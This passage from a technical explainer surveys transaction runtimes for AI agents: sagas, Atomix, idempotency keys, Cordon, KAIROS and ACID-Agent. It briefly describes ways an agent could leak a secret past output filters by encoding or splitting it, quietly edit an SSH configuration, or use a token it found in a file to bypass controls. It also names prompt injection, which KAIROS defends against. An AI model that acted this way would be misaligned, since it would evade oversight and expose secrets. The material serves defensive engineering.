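An older approach lets each step take effect and prepares a way to reverse it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to stop long transactions from holding on to data that short ones needed, which is also ATCC's concern. A saga is a long task written as a sequence of ordinary transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits when it finishes. Each step that may have to be reversed has a compensating transaction C. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

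T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A saga holds no locks between steps, so an agent can think for a minute without making anyone wait. For the refund, the steps and their compensating actions might be these:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| insert 12 refund rows | mark the rows as cancelled |
| refund $40 to each of 12 cards | charge each card $40 again |
| email 12 customers | send a correction |

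Only the first of these is dependable. Charging a card again may need the customer's permission, and the bank may decline the charge. A correction doesn't make recipients forget the first email, so it makes sense to send the email last, after every step that might fail.

Other programs can also see a saga's intermediate states. For example, an agent that tries to refund $60 just after the first step commits finds $480 of the $500 daily limit already used and refuses the customer. The saga then fails and cancels its 12 rows, which leaves room for the $60 refund, but its compensating actions don't reverse the other agent's refusal.

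Compensation can fail too, for example because the provider is down. The runtime needs a lasting record of which steps it has completed and which it has reversed, so it can keep trying after a crash. If the card issuer permanently declines the new charge, a person has to decide what to do.

### How Atomix decides when an effect is final

Atomix, a research runtime from February 2026, combines compensation with holding back the effects that nothing can reverse. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put a small piece of code called an adapter around each tool. The adapter names the resources that a call reads or changes and assigns the call's effect to a class:

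| Class | Example | When the tool runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | a hotel reservation, perhaps with a cancellation fee | immediately | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | writing a local file | at commit | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | an email or a bank transfer | at commit | Atomix never makes the call |

For the last two classes, the agent receives only a placeholder confirmation that Atomix has staged or queued the call, so the agent can't use a real result in its next step. If the company classes card refunds as irreversible and the provider rejects one, the agent will have finished its work before anyone finds out.

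An Atomix transaction then goes through five stages:

1. While the transaction is open, the agent calls tools, and Atomix records what they read and what effects they have or will have. Each transaction has a number, called an epoch, that gives its place in the order.
2. When no calls are still running, the orchestrator (the program that schedules the agents) seals the transaction. From then on it can't gain any reads or effects, and Atomix aborts it if a tool tries to add one.
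3. Atomix waits until earlier transactions that touch the same resources have committed or aborted.
4. It checks whether anyone has changed a resource since the agent read it, and runs any test that the developers have supplied.
5. If everything passes, Atomix releases the held calls and treats the reversible effects as final. Otherwise it discards the held calls and compensates for the rest in reverse order.

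For the third stage, Atomix keeps a number for each resource *r*, called its frontier. The orchestrator raises frontier(*r*) to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has finished. A transaction *T* with epoch *e*(*T*) may commit when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

Suppose the refund of payment 3107 has epoch 8 and a support agent's task with epoch 7 is working on the same payment. The refund has to wait, while refunds of other payments can go ahead. If the support task aborts, the frontier rises to 8 and the refund commits. If the support task marks the payment as disputed and commits, the refund's read is out of date, so Atomix aborts the refund before any money is paid, and the agent tries again with the new status.

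Commit has a weaker meaning in Atomix than in a database. A reversible effect, such as a hotel reservation, is visible to the hotel as soon as the agent makes the call, as in a saga. The commit only means that Atomix won't cancel it.

### How much to put in one transaction

Developers who connect Atomix to their system choose the size of a transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues advise choosing the smallest group of effects that must succeed or fail together. This is usually one phase of an agent's work, which is larger than a single tool call but smaller than a long workflow.

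The 12 refunds could form one transaction, but Atomix has to release held calls one at a time. If the provider accepts six refunds and then keeps rejecting the seventh, Atomix can't take the six back. It stops and records which calls went out and which failed. No runtime can avoid such partial completion unless the outside services let it prepare a call and confirm it later. This is another reason, besides the limit on savepoints, to give each customer a separate transaction.

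Each customer's transaction still contains two irreversible calls, the refund and the email. Atomix releases effects in the order it recorded them, so the agent should call the refund tool first. If the email then fails, the customer gets $40 without an explanation. If the email went first and the refund failed, the customer would be left waiting for money that isn't coming.

### What the experiments found

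Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of other methods, all built into the same test program. In the first test, GPT-4.1 handled customer requests in τ-bench, a simulated online shop. The test program made tool calls fail at random, either before the tool ran or after it had acted but before the reply arrived. It also injected timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failed compensations. A task counted as clean only if it succeeded and left no stray or repeated effects.

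The second test aborted tasks 100 times for each of five reasons and counted the emails that were still sent. The third had four agents work on two shared orders, with faults and an irreversible confirmation.

| Method | Clean tasks, with 30% of calls failing | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
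| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Lock, log and roll back | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 | 17% |

The email results are the most convincing. A saga sends the email and then has no useful compensating action to run. Holding the call until commit avoids this problem, and every method still delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. Two rival methods did as well as Atomix because the team had written special handling for the email tool. That handling took about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

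The first column should be read with more caution. Atomix and checkpoint replay are statistically tied, since each figure comes from only 30 tasks. Atomix without the waiting rule scored only 3%, which is odd because these tasks ran mostly one at a time, with little to wait for. The weaker methods may have differed from Atomix in another way, perhaps in how they retried failed calls. A failure rate of 30% is also far higher than a company would tolerate. In the combined test, Atomix tied with reserve-then-confirm, a lock on the whole workflow, and a final check for changed data.

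Atomix did well when agents competed for the same orders. Without coordination, four agents broke the shop's rules about five times per run, for example by changing the address on an order that another agent had cancelled. Locking each call separately hardly helped, because agents released the lock while planning their next step. Atomix and a lock on the whole workflow both prevented every violation in 100 runs. Agents waited 112 ms on average with the workflow lock, while Atomix recorded no waiting. These wait times exclude retries, which Atomix performs when a transaction's reads are out of date. With a model that thinks for 45 seconds, a retry could take longer than waiting for the lock.

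The bookkeeping itself is negligible, at 7.7 microseconds per step.

### Where Atomix depends on its developers

Atomix trusts what the adapters tell it, and some mistakes in them are dangerous. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

| Error in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| names too many resources | no harm, but less work in parallel |
| names too few resources | 66 broken rules |
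| puts an irreversible effect in the wrong class | 17 wrongly released effects |
| has no compensating action | 35 effects left in place, with an alert |

The orchestrator also has to follow the rules. When it raised a frontier too early, all 200 trials committed out of order. An agent that hangs can keep a frontier from rising, which blocks later work on that resource until the orchestrator gives up on the agent. A call that bypasses the adapters, such as an API request the agent makes itself with a token it found in a file, gets no protection.

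Atomix also does not check whether an action is sensible. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions the team gave it, and it rejected all 22 after the team added its own check before the commit. For the refund, the sum and the twin query belong in that check.

The prototype is a Python program of about 2,000 lines that runs in a single process. In simulated crashes, it never repeated an effect, but it lost the effect in every trial where the crash came before the tool had run.

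### Why restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's progress so that it can resume after a crash, but this introduces a new cause of duplicate payments. Suppose the last checkpoint comes just before the call to the payment provider, and the runtime crashes after the refund goes through. The restored agent has no record of the refund, so it makes the call again.

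Frameworks differ in how much they rerun. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph, a widely used framework, saves the workflow's state after each step, and that resuming from an earlier checkpoint reruns every later step, including its tool calls. CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as completed, but that doesn't help with the refund, because the checkpoint was saved before the refund call.

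Ordinary programs usually solve this problem with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the server receives the same key twice, it returns the saved result of the first request without repeating the action. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a program can then retry after a lost connection until it gets an answer, and the side effect will still happen only once.

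A language model makes these keys less reliable because it writes the request again from scratch after a restore. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ShiftGuard's) tested an agent that made up its own reference number for a transfer at a simulated bank. In all 10 trials with a restore, the agent chose a new number and the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in the 10 trials without a restore.

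The runtime should therefore build the key from facts that a restore doesn't change:

```python
provider.refund(
    payment_id=3107,
    amount=4000,                                  # cents
    idempotency_key="task-71/payment-3107/refund",
)
```

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* notes that Stripe's libraries can generate idempotency keys and retry automatically. Relying on the library isn't enough for a restored agent, because each generated key covers retries of one call and the restored agent makes a new call.

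According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete even a well-chosen key once it is 24 hours old, after which the same key starts a new request. If someone restores Friday's checkpoint on Monday, the key may no longer prevent a second refund. Stripe also compares the new request with the original and returns an error if they differ. An agent that rewords the reason for the refund would get this error, which is safe as long as the runtime doesn't retry with a new key.

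After a successful compensation, though, the runtime needs a new key. If it has cancelled a hotel reservation and the agent tries to book again, reusing the old key would return the confirmation of the cancelled booking. Most of Atomix's example keys include the epoch, which changes when a transaction restarts.

### Recording effects before and after each call

The runtime also needs its own record of the effects it has released, because a provider may discard a key and many services don't accept one. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) records each external call before making it and records the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, the call's status after the restart is "unknown", and the runtime doesn't treat the call as failed or repeat it. If the provider offers a way to look up past requests, the runtime can check whether the call went through.

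This record has to survive any restore the runtime performs. If the runtime wrote it inside the refund task's open transaction, a rollback would delete the only evidence that the money had been sent. The runtime can avoid this by writing the record over a second connection, which commits at once.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible effects and using a small model to compare each call made after a restore with the log. If the agent requests the same refund in different words, the system returns the recorded reply. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The idea is sensible, but the team hasn't built it, and the small model could misjudge a call. For a tool with a few well-defined fields, such as a refund, ordinary code can make the comparison.

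### Planarian and AgentRewind

*Always-On Agents* counted 27 works with rollback among 435, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. Fewer than 27 can undo a payment, because the count includes works that revert an agent's own memory and works that reverse a half-finished workflow, as well as works that undo effects outside the system. The survey judges the last kind to be the rarest. Two systems from the second half of 2026 set different limits on which effects they undo.

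*Planarian* takes snapshots of the agent's files and running processes, and sends the agent's calls to outside services through a proxy. For an SQL write, the proxy saves the old rows, runs the statement and records the keys of the affected rows, all in one transaction. This automates the `undo_71` table from the GoEx example. To roll back, Planarian runs the compensating statements in reverse order and then restores the files and processes. It added 3% to the completion time of 50 PostgreSQL tasks.

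Planarian rejects any outside call that it can't compensate for. The prototype handles only SQL, so it would refuse both the card refund and the email, which is safe but would keep the agent from finishing the task. The design also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. On a shared `payments` table, its undo could overwrite a dispute that a customer had filed in the meantime.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) undoes less than Atomix. It restores the agent's context and workspace files, but does not undo network requests or changes to outside services. It also leaves more to the agent, which decides when it is stuck, chooses which checkpoint to return to, and takes along a short note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

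| Version of AgentRewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent's history then no longer matched the files. A refund task would have the same mismatch after every rewind past a payment, since AgentRewind can't restore the payment provider's records. The low score without the note is consistent with *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which examined 95 failed runs of other agents and judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

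AgentRewind reads the steps before the chosen checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, so a refund made before the checkpoint isn't repeated. If the agent returns to a point before the refund, it may issue the refund again, and only an idempotency key or a record of released effects would prevent a second payment.

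## Cordon: one commit decision for a whole task

Atomix holds an email until the transaction commits, but then sends whatever the agent wrote. A gate that approves each tool call separately may also miss a harmful email, because the harm can come from a combination of calls. *Cordon* (June 2026), by Zheng Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a runtime of the same name that holds all of a task's effects and decides on them together.

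### A secret in a log

In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note on the fix and prepares a Slack message for the on-call staff. Each tool call looks acceptable, since the agent has to read the logs and the staff expect a message. But the key can pass from the logs into the summary, and then into the Slack channel. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would catch an exact copy, but could miss one that the agent had encoded or split in two.

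The refund task could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent reads the support notes on the 12 customers, summarises them and emails the summary to all 12. The agent is allowed to read the notes and to email these customers, but each customer would receive private details about the other 11.

Chen and colleagues give a short formal argument. Let *H* be the full history of a task and π(*H*) the part of it that a gate can observe. If *H* breaks a rule and another history *H*′ doesn't, but π(*H*) = π(*H*′), the gate can't distinguish the two. For example, a message might contain a key that the agent copied from public documentation in one run and from a production log in another. A gate that receives only the message has to allow both or block both. The argument is sound, but it shows only that some decisions need more information, not that a runtime can collect it reliably.

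### Shadow state and the effect outbox

Cordon intercepts each tool call just before it runs and attaches it to the task's transaction. If a tool can't describe what it will change, Cordon rejects the call or records that the call ran outside the transaction.

File writes and deletions go to a private copy, called shadow state. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can build on its own changes while everyone else reads the real files. Before a command runs, the prototype copies the workspace into a temporary directory, adds the task's earlier changes and blocks network access by default. Afterwards it records which files the command created, changed or deleted, including changes made by scripts the agent wrote. Copying takes longer for a larger workspace. The prototype's shadow state doesn't cover database rows, but for the refund, an open PostgreSQL transaction can keep the changes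 private, though it holds locks while it is open.

Messages and other outside actions go into an effect outbox. Each entry holds the destination, the content, the approval status, an idempotency key and links to the earlier results it is based on. The idea goes back at least to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), which used the word "real" for actions that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash. Gray's solution was to log these actions, carry them out only once the transaction commits, and number them so that the system can discard duplicates after a crash.

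A company can build a simple outbox for email in its own database, much as the payout program works from the `payments` table. In the example in arc42's *transactional outbox*, a guide for software architects, a separate relay program sends the message after the commit. If the payout program still sends the money, the refund could look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

-- the agent's UPDATE of payments goes here    UPDATE 12

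INSERT INTO outbox (task, payment_id, recipient, body)
SELECT 71, p.id, c.email,
       'We are refunding your duplicate charge of $40.'
FROM   payments p
JOIN   customers c ON c.id = p.customer_id
WHERE  p.refund_task = 71;                -- INSERT 0 12

SELECT count(*)                           -- emails with no refund
FROM   outbox o
LEFT JOIN payments p
       ON p.id = o.payment_id AND p.refund_task = 71
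WHERE  o.task = 71
  AND  p.id IS NULL;                      -- 0

COMMIT;
```

The agent writes only the UPDATE and the INSERT, and the runtime handles the other steps. Because the pending emails are rows, the runtime can check them with SQL before anyone receives one, and a ROLLBACK removes them along with the refunds. The relay can still send an email twice if it crashes before it marks the row as sent. As He and Yu note, outboxes and duplicate checks by the receiver don't guarantee that effects in different systems each happen exactly once.

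### Tracking where a result came from

Cordon labels every tool result. When a later call summarises a result, passes it to a command or puts it in a message, the runtime records the link in a graph. In the outage example, the graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. A rule can then trace the message back to the log and block the message, even if the key no longer appears in the text.

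The paper doesn't explain how Cordon decides that a sentence written by the model derives from a particular result, and this is the least certain part of the design. The model reads the log and writes new text, but the runtime can't observe which words in the log led to which words in the new text. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. A runtime could assume that everything the agent writes depends on everything it has read, but it would then also hold a message that says only "the payment service timed out 40 times". If it looked for matching values instead, it would miss any value the agent had rewritten.

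### The commit rule

A task's transaction has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works, while Cordon collects its file changes in shadow state and its outside actions in the outbox.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the changes, the pending actions, their origins and the agent's permissions as one unit.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards the changes, cancels the actions and keeps a record.

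The rule for committing a transaction *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*E* stands for the outside effects, and *W* and *D* for the local writes and deletions. *C*ₜ combines what the user wants, what the agent may do and what policy allows at time *t*. Cordon commits only if the whole task is valid under the current constraints, every outside effect is still pending, and Cordon can still undo every local change. If a manager withdraws a permission while the agent is working, validation uses the new permissions.

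Before it commits, Cordon writes a list of the staged files, planned deletions and pending effects to a recovery log. After a crash, the log shows how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| prepared, with no record of a command running | aborts |
| running, with some commands recorded | leaves the task for a person to review |
| being validated | validates again |
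| committing | finishes if the files still match the list, otherwise rolls back |
| effect already sent | sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt failed |

Most of the protection depends on the definition of "valid", for which the paper lists nine conditions. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and another keeps untrusted input from justifying a sensitive change. A third ties each human approval to one action, one destination and a limited time. The prototype also blocks tasks that delete too many files. A similar limit on updates would catch 4,180 refunds, but none of these rules would catch 12 refunds to the wrong customers.

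A stricter test compares the held result with one that somebody approved in advance. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a runtime that does this for PostgreSQL and other systems. In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 to `paid`. The agent's UPDATE makes that change, but a trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch holds the transaction open, finds both writes in an audit record and rolls back because the approved list contains only one. On 12 business tasks, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault and accepted every clean run. For the refund, the approved list would contain the 12 payments, so the runtime would catch an agent that chose 12 others. But the application has to produce the list independently of the agent, and for many tasks producing the list is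 most of the work.

### Results on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to test Cordon on 45 workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk: writes to sensitive files, the same writes hidden inside a command, secrets in outgoing messages, data derived from secrets leaving through a command, and mass deletions. In one workflow, the agent investigates a checkout problem and runs a helper command that looks routine but also adds data to the configuration of SSH, a program for remote logins. A gate that checks the request detects nothing unusual, but Cordon detects the change in shadow state.

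| Method | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The same team designed Cordon, wrote the workflows and built the adapters, which imitate types of defence and may do worse than the products themselves. All 45 workflows also contain a violation, so a runtime that blocked everything would score 45 too. ShiftGuard's pairs of harmful and harmless changes avoid this problem. On ordinary benchmarks, the agent solved 90.0% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% of a set of Terminal-Bench tasks either way. Cordon therefore doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work, but these scores don't show how often it would block a harmless summary of a log that contains a secret.

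The paper also reports that Cordon cut the average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%. That figure excludes the time spent waiting for approvals. With the waits included, only the runs that refused every risky action were faster:

| Response to approval requests | Average time | Model calls, all tasks | Tokens, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon not used | 25.6 s | 162 | 1.89 million |
| approve all | 31.4 s | 119 | 1.36 million |
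| reject all | 23.6 s | 125 | 1.42 million |
| mixed | 31.1 s | 127 | 1.45 million |

Part of the saving comes from rejected tasks, because the agent doesn't spend time or tokens on the remaining steps. A company therefore shouldn't expect its harmless tasks to run faster. Early rejection probably doesn't explain the whole saving, since the agent made the fewest model calls when the test approved everything, but the paper doesn't separate the causes. The figures imply that an approval took only 12 or 13 seconds in these tests, and a busy employee would usually take longer.

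The rollback test used five scripted tasks and no model. Each task made a bad change, rolled it back and checked whether work could continue. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 ms, and all 15 checks passed. Two common commands in Git, the version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences behind and passed none of the checks. Adding Git's cleanup command raised the number of passes to 12 of 15, and the three failures came from a task that had changed file permissions.

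Cordon's rollback is fast partly because it prepares for the undo in advance. The total time, including the bad step and the check, was 179 ms for Cordon and 100 to 111 ms for Git. Both times are negligible next to a model call. The test covered only local files, so the 4.17 ms doesn't apply to a database or to anything that has already left the system.

### When the agent needs a reply

As with Atomix, the agent must finish its work without real replies to the calls that Cordon is holding. If a confirmation email has to include the payment provider's refund number, the agent can't complete it, because the provider issues the number only after making the refund, and Cordon releases the refund call only after the agent has finished. Porter, Hofmann and colleagues (2009) described the same problem in *Operating System Transactions*, for a version of Linux with transactions. A program that sends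 a message inside a transaction and waits for the reply can wait forever, because the system may hold the message until the commit. They left it to programmers to avoid this when writing their programs, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs.

Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS, a runtime for agents in a virtual machine that checks their network requests and their use of files in the working directory. It defends against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. When KAIROS can't yet tell whether an effect is legitimate, it treats it in one of three ways:

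| Effect | What KAIROS does |
|---|---|
| a change to a file | applies it to a private copy |
| a request whose reply only reports success | holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| a request whose answer the agent needs | decides before sending it |

The KAIROS results support holding doubtful effects instead of refusing them. On AgentDojo, a standard test for these attacks, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent still completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

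Stand-in replies become less useful as they accumulate. In a test of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their completion rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. If KAIROS later refuses a held request, it has to notify the agent, as after any rollback.

Some tools can avoid the problem by offering a price quote or a temporary reservation, which gives the agent an answer without a final effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* mentions negotiation as a case where neither helps, because an agent can't learn how a supplier responds to an offer without making it. The refund company could commit the refunds first and write the emails in a second transaction, once it has the numbers. But if the second check finds a mistake in the refunds, the company will already have sent the money.

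### Effects that Cordon has already released

Validation is the last chance to stop an outside effect. After Cordon posts the Slack message, someone can delete it, but colleagues may already have copied the key. The company then has to replace the key, which is a compensating action like those in Atomix. Other people's reactions are harder to reverse. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, the supplier may already have started work.

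Like Atomix, Cordon has to release outside effects one at a time. If Slack is down, the note on the fix may appear in the workspace while the on-call staff receive no message. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* rates Cordon's protection against duplicated effects as partial, because Cordon relies on tools that can safely receive the same request twice. The paper also notes that Cordon handles one task at a time. Two tasks could each pass validation and still both refund the same customer, unless the database or a scheduler such as Atomix's prevents it.

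### Agentic Transaction: a commit that depends on the result

Cordon's conditions mostly concern permission, such as whether a piece of data may go to a particular place. Sun and colleagues, who introduced the term "agentic transaction" in an August 2026 paper, want the commit to depend on whether the agent has done the task properly. If the result does not meet the task's conditions, the system rolls back or compensates for the agent's actions.

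They built a data-analysis agent, ACID-Agent, on this principle. In each cycle, the agent explores the data with read-only code, writes and runs the analysis, and then validates the result. If the result passes, it becomes part of the workspace. Otherwise, the system discards the attempt and retries, up to twice.

Nobody has written down the right answer in advance, so the validation relies on indirect signs: execution errors, a model's review of the work, and a measure of confidence. For a piece of text *y* with *n* tokens in a context *c*, the confidence is

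exp((1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *c*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁))

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, it is 0.6. The system calculates the confidence of important code twice, with and without the notes from the exploration. Suppose the agent filters on `state_code = 7` because it found that 7 means "paid" in this company's data. The notes should make that filter much more likely. If they barely change the confidence, the agent may have guessed, and the system retries. This can also reject correct code that any model would have written without looking at the data.

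Sun and colleagues compared ACID-Agent with the coding agent Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, and ran both with the same two models:

| Model | Agent | Score | Code steps | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Code | 64.0% | 9.4 | 405,000 | $0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | ACID-Agent | 74.6% | 22.8 | 348,000 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 74.2% | 8.8 | 289,000 | $0.12 |
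| GLM-5.2 | ACID-Agent | 77.4% | 22.5 | 367,000 | $0.61 |

The 10.6% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is a gain of 10.6 percentage points with Qwen. The gain with GLM was 3.2 points. ACID-Agent took more than twice as many code steps with both models. Token use fell with Qwen but rose with GLM, and the cost with GLM was also about five times as high.

Discarding failed attempts seems to account for much of the benefit. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, ACID-Agent scored 90.0%, but 78.3% when failed steps could still change the workspace and the agent's memory. Claude Code, run three times with the majority answer taken, scored 75.2% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens as ACID-Agent, so the gain doesn't come simply from using more computation.

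In these tasks, the agent answers questions from a fixed set of files. It sends no payments, and nobody else changes the data while it works. The results therefore show that transactions can help an agent reach the right answer, but not whether ACID-Agent could undo a refund. A confidence threshold would also be a risky basis for paying out money. The refund runtime can instead use an exact condition, such as the query that looks for each payment's twin, and run it during validation alongside Cordon's permission checks.
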